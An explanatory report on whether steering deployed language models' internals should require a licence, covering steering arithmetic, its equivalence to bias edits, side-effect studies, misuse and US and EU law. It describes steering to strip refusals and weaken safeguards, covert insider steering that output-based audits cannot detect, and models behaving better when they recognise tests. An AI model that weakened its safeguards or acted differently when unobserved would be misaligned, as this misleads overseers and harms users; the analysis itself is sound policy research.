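# Should access to steering deployed models' internals require a licence?

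## What is steering a model's internals, and who can do it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most people who want different answers from a model type different instructions. Steering instead alters the numbers inside the model's calculation while it is running, which can make the answers more formal, more cheerful or less likely to contain a refusal. The people using the model see only the answers. A licence requirement would make it illegal to steer models that others use without first getting permission from a public authority. Whether that would be wise depends a good deal on how steering works and who can do it.

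### Weights, layers and activations

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies a list by large tables of fixed numbers, performs a few other operations, and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

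A model's weights are its fixed numbers. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every user and every question. They include bias terms, the constants that some layers add after multiplying. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes for each input. Abdullah and Mahajani, in *Steering smarter*, liken the units of the network to brain cells and the activations to their firing patterns. A pocket calculator is perhaps a plainer comparison, with the weights as the wiring and the activations as the digits partway through a sum. Reading or changing either kind of number requires internals access, which someone who can only send prompts does not have.

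### The steering formula

The simplest kind of steering adds one fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's activations, v is a list of the same length that represents a direction linked to some behaviour, and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α reverses the direction. The later layers then use h′ instead of h.

To find v, an operator collects two sets of example texts that differ in the trait of interest, runs both through the model, records the activations at the chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the rule as

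v = (1/n_B) Σ b_j − (1/n_A) Σ a_i

where the a_i are the activations from n_A examples of the behaviour to suppress and the b_j come from n_B examples of the behaviour to bring out. The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets share, such as topic and grammar, and leaves what separates them. Operators usually pick the layer by trial, on examples they have held back for the purpose.

Methods for making steering vectors differ mainly in how many examples they use. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts (such as "I love this" and "I hate this"), while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. Both assume that a trait lies along a roughly straight direction in the space of activations, which seems to be true of many traits but not all. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker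 and colleagues, 2026) mentions the days of the week, which models appear to arrange in a circle.

A toy model with three activations instead of thousands shows the arithmetic. Suppose two formal letters give the activations (3, 1, 4) and (3, 1, 2), and two chatty messages give (0, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The formal average is (3, 1, 3) and the chatty average is (1, 2, 1), so

v = (3, 1, 3) − (1, 2, 1) = (2, −1, 2)

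Now a user asks for a note to a neighbour, and the layer produces h = (1, 3, 0). With α = 0.5 the steered activations are

h′ = (1, 3, 0) + 0.5 × (2, −1, 2) = (2, 2.5, 1)

and the note should come out a little stiffer. With α = −0.5 they are (0, 3.5, −1), and it should come out breezier.

Choosing α takes care because a value that is too small has no effect and one that is too large garbles the text. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) looks back on the work that introduced the term "steering vector", which at first meant a vector that made a model reproduce one exact sentence. The same work later included a direction for sentiment, built from positive and negative restaurant reviews and tested on a small model. The sentence "the desserts were very bland" did not change at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty". A strong push in the opposite direction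 turned a compliment about the taste of the food into text that ended "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

A steering vector takes up very little space. One with 8,192 numbers, at two bytes each, is about 16 kilobytes. For Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta whose activations are 4,096 numbers wide, the vector is half that size, while the model's eight billion weights fill about 16 gigabytes at the same precision. Because a vector can be sent in an ordinary web request, an authority would find it very hard to control steering by restricting the circulation of vectors.

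### Why steering and weight editing are hard to separate

Suppose the last step of a layer multiplies some intermediate numbers z by a table of weights W, adds a bias b, and adds the result to the running total r that arrived from below:

h = r + Wz + b

Steering at that point gives

h′ = r + Wz + b + αv = r + Wz + (b + αv)

As the brackets show, anyone who replaces the stored bias b with b + αv and runs the model without steering gets exactly the same activations as steering would give, and therefore the same behaviour. In the toy model, let r + Wz be (0.5, 3, −1) and b be (0.5, 0, 1), which add up to the h of (1, 3, 0) above. Adding half of v, (1, −0.5, 1), to b gives a new bias of (1.5, −0.5, 2). With that bias stored, the activations are (2, 2.5, 1), the same as with steering.

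A rule that required a licence for changing activations at run time, but not for changing weights, would be easy to sidestep, because the operator could build the change into the model file beforehand on a private machine and then serve that file. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) shows that this also works for steering in which the push depends on the current activations. Its change goes into both the weights (W) and the biases (b), and the result is an ordinary model file that needs no special software to run. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trains its steering vectors instead of computing them from averages, and describes them as "layer-wise biases".

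A drafter would need to know the limits of this equivalence. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". This is true of the weight matrices alone, because no change to W adds the same constant for every z. An offset can go in a bias term, but many current models, including the Llama family, have no bias terms at the relevant places, so an editor has to add them first. Alternatively, the editor can use a different operation, which Glass and colleagues do build into W. Replacing W with W − ddᵀW removes from the activations whatever lies along a direction d of length one, and researchers have used this to strip out refusals. The position of the bias also matters. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that a bias deeper inside a layer, before the layer's non-linear steps, does not act like a vector added at the output.

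Steering can also be more selective than a stored bias, which acts on every token of every conversation. It can apply to one customer's requests or to a single token. Some steering also can't be built into the model's weights. Zhu and Khalili prove that when the push follows the slope of a smooth score for the behaviour, it can be built in exactly only if that score is at most quadratic. Otherwise it has to be applied while the model runs. A rule that covers only weights or only steering would therefore miss some ways of changing the model's behaviour.

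Two other papers describe looser versions of the same link. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) finds that small changes to weights and small changes to activations match to a first approximation, though this may not hold for large changes. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a way to turn the effect of a written prompt into lasting weight changes. A definition of steering based on the technique will probably always have loopholes, while one based on the result (altering the behaviour of a model that others use) would cover a great deal of ordinary prompt writing.

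### How steering differs from prompts and fine-tuning

A system prompt is text that a developer or business customer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, which changes many weights at once and requires data and computing time. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) roughly compares these methods and steering to different ways of changing how a ball rolls through hills. Fine-tuning reshapes the hills, prompting moves the ball's starting point, and steering deflects its path.

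| Method | What changes | Trace in the prompt | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text that goes in | Yes, and users can sometimes extract it | Delete the text |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights | None | Go back to an earlier file |
| Steering | Activations, during use | None | Stop adding the vector |
| Bias edit | One bias term, a few thousand weights | None | Subtract the vector from the bias |

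Steering is easy to switch on and off. This is a large part of its appeal, but Ostermann and colleagues note that it also complicates attribution and accountability. If a model behaves oddly while it is being steered, someone who later inspects its weights file may find no sign of why.

An outsider also cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it is being steered. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) proves this for a related technique, in which a host adjusts the scores of candidate tokens just before the program picks one. Any pattern of answers that the original model could have given can be produced exactly by some adjustment, or by a different model with no adjustment. Camargo argues, without a separate proof, that the same holds for activation steering, but allows that timing measurements, controlled experiments or privileged access for an auditor might still reveal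 the intervention.

### The four kinds of operator

An operator here is any person or organisation that can steer or edit a model others use. There are four kinds, and they have little in common.

Developers' own staff have the fullest access, and much of their steering is research and safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes tests that steer against the model's internal signs of recognising that its work is being graded, and others that suppress signs of recognising a test. Developers run such tests because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. When Anthropic steered an earlier model this way, it found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. A licensing rule that slowed this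 work would harm safety.

Developers can also steer the product itself. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the Fable 5 card, which listed steering vectors among several methods for limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, without notifying the user. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the safeguards affected roughly 0.03% of traffic, and decided after criticism to make them visible. The card's changelog for 11 June 2026 records that they were replaced with a system that passes such requests to another model. The card does not establish how often steering was used rather than the other methods, but the episode shows that a leading developer was ready to use it on paying customers.

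The second group is customers whose supplier gives them controls. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a post from November 2024, described customers adjusting how concise a model was or giving a customer service agent a brand's voice. Goodfire had retired the interface for this by February 2026. Such customers may see only labelled controls, never the model's weights or activations.

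Companies that host models, often ones that somebody else trained, run them on software called an inference engine. A popular one, vLLM, does not by itself let the host alter activations, but a free add-on from IBM does, as Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *vLLM Hook v1*. A settings file specifies the vector, the layers and the strength, and the host can override them for each request. Ko, Fang and colleagues argue that providers want to patch faults in a live model as it runs, because taking it down to retrain it would disrupt everyone who depends on it. A second add-on, *vLLM-lens*, is available on PyPI. It comes from a UK government code repository and plugs into a tool for testing models. It is unclear how many commercial hosts steer the models they serve.

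The last group is people who run open-weight models, from university laboratories to hobbyists. They need nobody's permission to reach the internals, because the weights are on their own machines. Glass and colleagues at Brunel University of London edited five such models, shortening their answers or removing their refusals, to find out whether the changes would survive later training. Others edit models for style or out of curiosity. A hobbyist who keeps the altered model on a laptop is not an operator in the sense used here, but becomes one by offering it to other people or publishing the edited file.

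### Licences and their neighbours

A licence is permission from a public authority, or a body it empowers, without which the work is illegal. Doctors need one to practise. Certification is a voluntary credential, so a restaurant may hire a wine waiter who has not taken the sommelier's exams. Registration is a duty to notify an authority of one's name, with no test of competence. Someone in England who starts selling home-made cakes has to register as a food business with the local council, which cannot refuse the application. A permit allows one particular project, such as a house extension, and lapses when the work is done. Everyday titles do not always follow these definitions, and an American "registered nurse" holds a licence. The "licence" that comes with a downloaded model is a set of copyright and contract terms from the developer, not permission from a public authority.

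A licensing scheme must also specify what it licenses. In medicine, the law licenses surgeons, hospitals and drugs separately, and each check catches different failures. To license individuals, the authority would test whether the engineer who sets α understands what it may do. To license an organisation, it would examine records, supervision and who can log in to the servers, and the engineers might need no qualification. Only a licence for organisations fits a customer firm whose staff move a slider without knowing that it controls a vector.

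A third possibility is to license the model itself. An authority could approve a particular weights file and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any number in the file does. An inspector could then detect a bias edit, which would change the fingerprint, but not the equivalent steering, which would leave the file unchanged.

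## What can go wrong when someone steers a deployed model?

Whether an authority should license engineers, companies or models depends on what it hopes to prevent. One risk is a mistake, such as a tutoring company making its chatbot friendlier and failing to notice that it now gets sums wrong. Better testing would probably catch that. Another risk is that an outsider gets hold of a model and uses it for fraud, which calls for security and identity checks. A third is that an engineer with authorised access, or the company's own management, secretly changes what the model tells its users. A licensing exam would not stop these insiders, because they would pass it.

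### Mistakes by well-meaning operators

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a product that the tutoring company might well have used. Auto Steer turned a plain request, such as to be funny, into a set of changes to a model's activations. The researchers tried 14 such requests on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Each model answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam in 57 subjects, and wrote out its reasoning before answering. For comparison, the researchers also put the same requests in the prompt.

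The smaller model got 64% of the questions right with no request, 66% with the request in the prompt and 46% with Auto Steer. The larger model scored 86%, 87% and 73% respectively. Auto Steer changed the style more than prompting did, but it made the answers harder to follow. Another language model rated their coherence out of five, and the smaller model averaged 4.6 with prompting and 2.2 with steering. The worst result came from steering the smaller model to be "educational and accessible", which is what a tutoring company would ask for. Its accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing among four options. The researchers counted a response with no properly marked answer as wrong, so some of the loss is garbled text rather than lost knowledge.

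Auto Steer seems to be a bad case. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the same 70-billion-weight Llama model towards honesty and compassion, and its most robust method kept the model's MMLU score within about three points of normal. An operator who chooses the method and strength carefully can apparently avoid most of the damage, at least on the tests they think to run.

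*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested how steering affects a model's performance on other tests, using four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, in each direction, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three general tests within a set limit, then checked that setting on new questions. With a limit of three percentage points, 40 of 55 settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of one point, only 9 of 24 did, though Raj notes that cautious statistics may explain some of those failures.

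Raj then tested the models with the three-point settings on arithmetic word problems that had not been used to choose the strength. Accuracy fell by about ten points on average. There were only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically significant in just 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

Free writing revealed further faults that multiple-choice questions could not show. Steering against hallucination (making things up) slightly increased it, and so did steering towards it. Raj also compared answers in sets of three, one steered each way and one unsteered. In 12 of 288 sets, all from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer was still running when it hit a limit of 4,096 tokens. A company that hosts such a model pays for the excess text and also disappoints the customer.

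Other side effects change how a model answers more than what it can do. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, such as concision and admitting uncertainty. They steered three open-weight models towards and away from each behaviour that responded reliably, about 50 per model. Another model then scored every answer for all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average. The changes were mostly modest, typically 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, but steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007.

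The side effects between two traits can differ depending on which one is steered. In one of the models, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Engineers often check for side effects by measuring how closely two steering vectors point the same way. That measure gives the same figure for both directions, so it cannot be right about both effects in such a pair. Across all the pairs, it explained at most 23% of the variation. Ong and colleagues' method, which is based on how the unsteered model passes information from layer to layer, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. An examiner could reasonably ask a would-be operator about the weakness of the common check. A software supplier could also build the better method into its product,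 so that operators would not need to know about that weakness.

Steering a model to fix one problem can also change its political leanings. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models to hallucinate less and found that the models' agreement with political statements also moved, with shifts ranging from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. A newspaper that steered its chatbot to invent fewer facts could therefore make it partisan. In *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) steered models to write in a given language, and the results also varied a good deal with the model and the pair of languages.

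An operator can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this even for aims as harmless as tidy formatting, and recommends that companies test steered models against deliberate attacks before release. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering weakened safeguards while scores for general knowledge typically changed by less than 5%.

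All these experiments used open-weight models that are small by current standards. Sprejer and colleagues mention an earlier study of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which also found unpredictable side effects and, at extreme steering strengths, incoherent text. In their own results, the larger model lost less accuracy than the smaller one. The exact figures may not apply to the biggest models now in use, but operators of those models probably also need to test for more than the intended change.

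### Misuse by outsiders

In February 2026 *Science* published *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin. Several news reports that month described its method as a way to steer AI models towards hundreds of ideas with little computing power. The method finds the patterns of activations that go with a concept and then strengthens or weakens them. The researchers did this for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, on large open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek.

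UC San Diego's own account, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, reports that finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on a single A100, a data-centre chip first sold in 2020, and required fewer than 500 examples. At that rate, all 512 concepts would take up to eight and a half hours.

Much of the work was benign. Steering helped models translate code between programming languages, and the same patterns helped detect hallucinations. But one steered model described a satellite photograph of the Earth as part of a NASA plot to hide that the planet is flat, and another called the COVID vaccine poisonous. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards. The catalogue of concepts has since grown. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts in three models, and each vector was separated from its nearest neighbour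 by more than 2.4 times the estimated error in its direction.

At these prices, equipment and data will keep few people out. The barrier is access to the model's internals. The researchers could not test closed commercial models such as Claude, because the companies do not give outsiders access to the activations. To steer one of those, a criminal would have to steal the weights, break into the servers or pose as a legitimate customer of a supplier that offers steering controls. A thief who has the weights can also fine-tune them, so steering gives the thief convenience more than extra power. An open-weight model requires no break-in, and enforcing a licence is a separate difficulty.

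Researchers disagree about whether the problem will grow. Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, notes that Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, can already partly recover from steering, and suggests preparing for the technique to fail. These findings could both be true if larger models respond more strongly to steering but are also better at correcting for it. The question will remain open until someone runs the better experiments on larger models that the post calls for.

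### Abuse by insiders or by the company

The people with the easiest access are those the company trusts. In the paper on undisclosed steering discussed earlier, Camargo describes what they might do with it. An assistant could become slightly more likely to recommend one brand and to mention its rivals' faults. A government could require hosts to present a policy in terms of safety and never in terms of cost. A host could try hardest to influence the users who seem easiest to persuade. All of this can be done without false statements, by changing which true statements come up most often.

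Camargo gives a short proof that no one can detect from the output alone that a host is adjusting word scores. Let P(w) be the probability that the model gives to each possible next word w, and let Q(w) be the probability that the host would prefer. The proof requires only that Q(w) is zero wherever P(w) is zero.

The model gives each word a score z(w), and P(w) is proportional to e^z(w). The host adds to each score the amount

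s(w) = log(Q(w) / P(w))

The new probability of each word is then proportional to

P(w) × e^s(w) = P(w) × Q(w) / P(w) = Q(w)

The values of Q already add up to one, so the new probabilities are exactly Q. A second company's training could happen to produce a model that gives Q without any adjustment. Its customers would see the same words with the same frequency, so no number of answers would reveal which company is adjusting its model.

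Suppose a user asks about a manufacturer's vans, and the model's next word will be either "reliable", with probability 0.4, or "overpriced", with probability 0.6. The host wants to change these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, so it adds log 2 (about 0.69) to the score for "reliable" and log ⅓ (about −1.10) to the score for "overpriced". The probabilities become 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2. A rival's model trained on more favourable reviews of the vans might give the same probabilities without any interference.

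The same conclusion holds for simple activation steering. It is equivalent to editing the model's biases, so nobody can tell from the model's answers whether the host is steering it or has changed its weights.

Despite this result, an auditor can still detect a slant by asking an assistant to compare brand A with brand B, then B with A, a few hundred times in different words, and finding that it favours A. But the auditor cannot tell from the answers why it does so. The cause might be the training data, a hidden prompt, the documents that the assistant looked up, or steering. The slant may also come and go while the model's name and weights stay the same. Enforcing a rule against undisclosed steering would therefore require evidence from inside the company, such as disclosure or attestation (cryptographic proof of what software is running).

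Camargo's paper describes a possibility. It documents no cases and states that it does not establish that any major provider does this. The nearest known example is probably Anthropic's limit on requests about building frontier models, though the company had described that limit in a public document.

One documented case of an unauthorised change to a chatbot involved its prompt, not the model's internals. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said on X the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th. The change instructed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, which broke the company's policies, and whoever made it had bypassed the usual review. xAI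 promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock.

The statement did not name the person. The incident does show that someone with access can change what a widely used chatbot tells the public, and that a company's review process may fail to prevent it. Users spotted the change within hours because it was clumsy. A slight push on the activations would have been much harder to notice. Publishing the change would also help less, because anyone can read a prompt, but a person who cannot run the model cannot interpret a list of several thousand numbers. It is not obvious that a licence would have made a difference. It would have given an authority something to revoke afterwards, and perhaps given the company a stronger reason to require two people to approve every change.

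### How much does steering add to prompting and fine-tuning?

A few lines of text were enough to cause the Grok incident. If operators can do most of the same harm with prompts or further training, a licence that covers only steering would achieve little.

Steering has often been less effective than prompting or fine-tuning. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. Prompting beat every steering method they tried, and fine-tuning came second. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison was unfair to one family of steering methods. When they chose the steering directions more carefully, those methods did nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights.

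*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for side effects as well as effectiveness on two of Google's small Gemma 2 models. Some steering methods produced more of the desired concept than a well-written prompt, but each of those also did more damage on a combined measure of language quality, ability and safety. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model, as changes from the unaltered model's scores. A language model marked every answer from 0 to 2 on each quality. "Other languages" means Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

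| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Steering by difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Best trained steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

Steering by difference of averages, the simple method behind the formula h′ = h + αv, had about a third of the effect of a prompt and reduced relevance more than twice as much. It also did far worse outside English, which should concern companies that test in only one language but sell in several. The best trained method had the largest effect in the table and reduced relevance less than full fine-tuning did, although Yang and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on only 13 concepts here and the other methods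 on 50.

Fine-tuning also has side effects. Siu and colleagues cite work in which training on data unrelated to safety made models less safe and less fair, and other work in which training on people's preferences made them more sycophantic. Training a model on one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds that steering can produce it too. On this evidence, steering is riskier than prompting but not clearly riskier than fine-tuning, which requires no licence.

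Sceptics go further and doubt that serious companies will rely on steering at all. Training adjusts a model until it does what the trainer wants. A simple steering vector is computed only from the average difference between two sets of examples, without checking what the model does when the vector is applied. Yang and colleagues give much the same explanation for why trained methods outperform untrained ones. A company that can afford training may collect better examples and train on them instead. A steering licence would then cover a technique that its holders seldom used.

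There are reasons to think steering will remain in use. Some qualities are hard to capture in a prompt or training examples, but a model may already have a usable direction for them. Beaglehole and colleagues report that steering sometimes improved performance more than prompting did. An operator can also adjust the strength of steering gradually, which is awkward to do in a prompt.

The most distinctive risk of steering is probably that it can be turned on and off quickly. A host can steer one customer's answers for an afternoon, and an auditor who checks the weights the next morning will find no trace of it. This helps a dishonest insider much more than it helps a careless engineer or a thief.

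## Has anyone proposed such a licence, and would the law allow it?

Nobody seems to have proposed a licence specifically for steering. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) comes closest. It proposes that engineers who build commercial AI products should need a licence, as doctors do. Most lawmakers are instead writing rules for companies and their models. In the United States, a licence would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and whether it did would depend heavily on its conditions.

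### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that companies racing to release AI products have reasons to cut corners, and that neither customers nor officials can easily tell a well-built system from a bad one. Lawsuits rarely help, partly because victims struggle to show which engineering decision hurt them, which is something the engineers know. Sharma's opening example is the software that developers rushed out in 2020 to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. One review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, and hospitals had already used some of these tools on patients.

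Under Sharma's proposal, Congress would create a federal licensing board that included both practitioners and members of the public. Engineers would need an approved education that included safety and ethics, and would have to prove their competence. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical standards. Sharma's model for these is the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, one edition of which took thousands of experts six years to produce. A tribunal could fine engineers who broke the standards, restrict their work or revoke their licences. People harmed by careless work could also sue for malpractice, and courts would judge the engineer by the profession's customary practice instead of a jury's own idea of what was reasonable.

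Sharma lets the board define AI engineering, but suggests that it must include training models and probably includes configuring them. On that reading, an engineer who steers a commercial chatbot would need a licence. University researchers and open-source contributors would not, because Sharma would require licences only for people who offer a product or service to the public. It is unclear whether a customer's employee who moves a slider marked "friendlier" would need a licence.

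An exam would do little about dishonest insiders, but Sharma relies more on what happens afterwards. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to tilt a chatbot's answers towards an advertiser's vans without telling users. An unlicensed engineer who objects might lose the job, but a licensed one can reply that the profession forbids it and that obeying could end their career. Sharma also expects employers to make fewer such demands, since they would probably be paying for the malpractice insurance.

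Sharma also wants one named person to answer for the whole product. After a hotel walkway in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for every part of it. An AI engineer who signed off a release would likewise answer for any steering in it. The rule would work less well for a steering vector that someone switches on for an afternoon after the sign-off, and the tribunal would usually depend on a colleague to report it.

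Bryan Choi, another law professor, has suggested treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases but doubts that AI engineering has enough agreed practice to judge anyone by. Sharma replies that licensing would force the field to agree on standards, and that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. Choi's doubt is partly justified for steering. If an exam had been written a year before Ong and colleagues' study, candidates might have earned marks for relying on the common check for side effects that the study found so weak.

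Sharma concedes that licensed professions sometimes protect their members at the public's expense, by keeping newcomers out or going easy on bad practitioners. The suggested remedies include giving at least half the board's seats to people who do not practise, funding the board properly and letting a separate agency enforce the standards. Other professions offer a good deal of evidence on whether such remedies work, since the question applies to licensing in general.

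Licences could also be issued to either people or firms. Sharma prefers licensing people because engineers can take their licences with them when they leave to start a rival, whereas a company licence would tie talent to the biggest employers. That argument applies better to developers and hosts than to customers such as a tutoring company, which may have no engineer to license.

The idea has come up in Congress, at least in passing. The policy adviser David Evan Harris mentioned the paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

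### An older dispute over software engineers

Programmers have had a similar argument about licences. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998. The following year the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed such licences because it thought the field's knowledge was too immature for a licence to assure the public that software was safe. A national exam still opened in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it when the council that ran it decided to stop offering it after 2019.

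The lack of demand had a legal cause as well as a cultural one. Many American states don't require a licence for engineers who work on their employer's products, as most programmers and most people who steer models do. A steering licence with the same exemption would exclude nearly everyone it was meant to cover.

The lack of licensing for programmers has helped to perpetuate itself. As Sharma notes, American courts have generally refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers, because programmers have no licence and no binding code of ethics. Without such cases, courts have had little occasion to work out what careful programming requires, so critics of licensing can keep saying that the field has no standards on which to base a licence.

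In a speech in Edinburgh in September 2026, Emma Logan, deputy president of the British Computer Society, the UK's chartered institute for IT, compared AI with medicine, law and engineering and called for standards and accountability. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports the speech and a survey in which four in five of the society's members said they wanted recognised ethical training or certification. O'Sullivan reports no demand for a licence. Logan was mainly referring to AI assurance, whose practitioners check systems that other people have built.

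### Rules for companies and models in the United States

Members of Congress have concentrated on the largest developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build frontier models (the most capable ones) would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally, and how they protect unpublished weights. Breaches could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

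The draft's duties on internal use come closest to covering steering by a developer's own staff. But the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that quietly favours one make of van falls far below that threshold. Most hosts and customers would also fall below the revenue limit.

The draft would also suspend state laws on developing AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate the models' use and deployment, so a state could probably still license the steering of deployed models. But a host can store the same vector in the model's biases before release, and a court might well call that development. The state then couldn't require a licence for this method during the suspension, even though users would see the same answers as with steering.

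In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The senators had published no text by mid-September. A power to block releases resembles a licence for the model but, like any check made only before release, it would miss steering that an operator starts afterwards.

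The most recent proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November but had not yet released the bill's text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could add stronger rules. As of early December 2026, none of these three federal proposals appears to have become law, and their published descriptions mention no licence for individual engineers.

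Illinois has gone further than Congress and enacted a law that requires an audit of AI developers. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession to carry it out does not yet exist. An auditor with access to a company's servers could look for undisclosed steering, so the case for licensing auditors may be stronger than the case for licensing the engineers they inspect. The law's future is uncertain because, Roll Call reports, Trahan's office named it among the state laws that the June draft would "federalize".

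The White House has relied on voluntary commitments, which companies made when they signed its Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. A company could extend such commitments to steering without any licence, for example by logging each change and requiring two people to approve it.

### The European compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. European Commission guidelines treat it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third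 of the computing power used to train the original model.

Steering falls far short, as Llama-3-8B shows. Meta trained its 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. To find a steering vector, an operator only has to run the model on some examples, which takes about two operations per weight per token. With 500 examples of 200 tokens each, the total is

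2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (500 × 200) = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations

The threshold is 150 million times higher. Using the vector afterwards adds roughly 8,000 operations per token to the 16 billion the model already needs, and none of that is training. Ordinary fine-tuning would also fall below the threshold. Retraining all of the model's weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold.

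The figure is only an indication, so the Commission could in principle decide that steering had changed a model's systemic risk, perhaps by removing its refusals. Orrick also points to an exception for a company that sells the modified model under its own name or trademark, which might apply to some hosts. Otherwise, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a smaller change. Orrick concludes that the original provider remains responsible, though it may not know about the change, and advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts.

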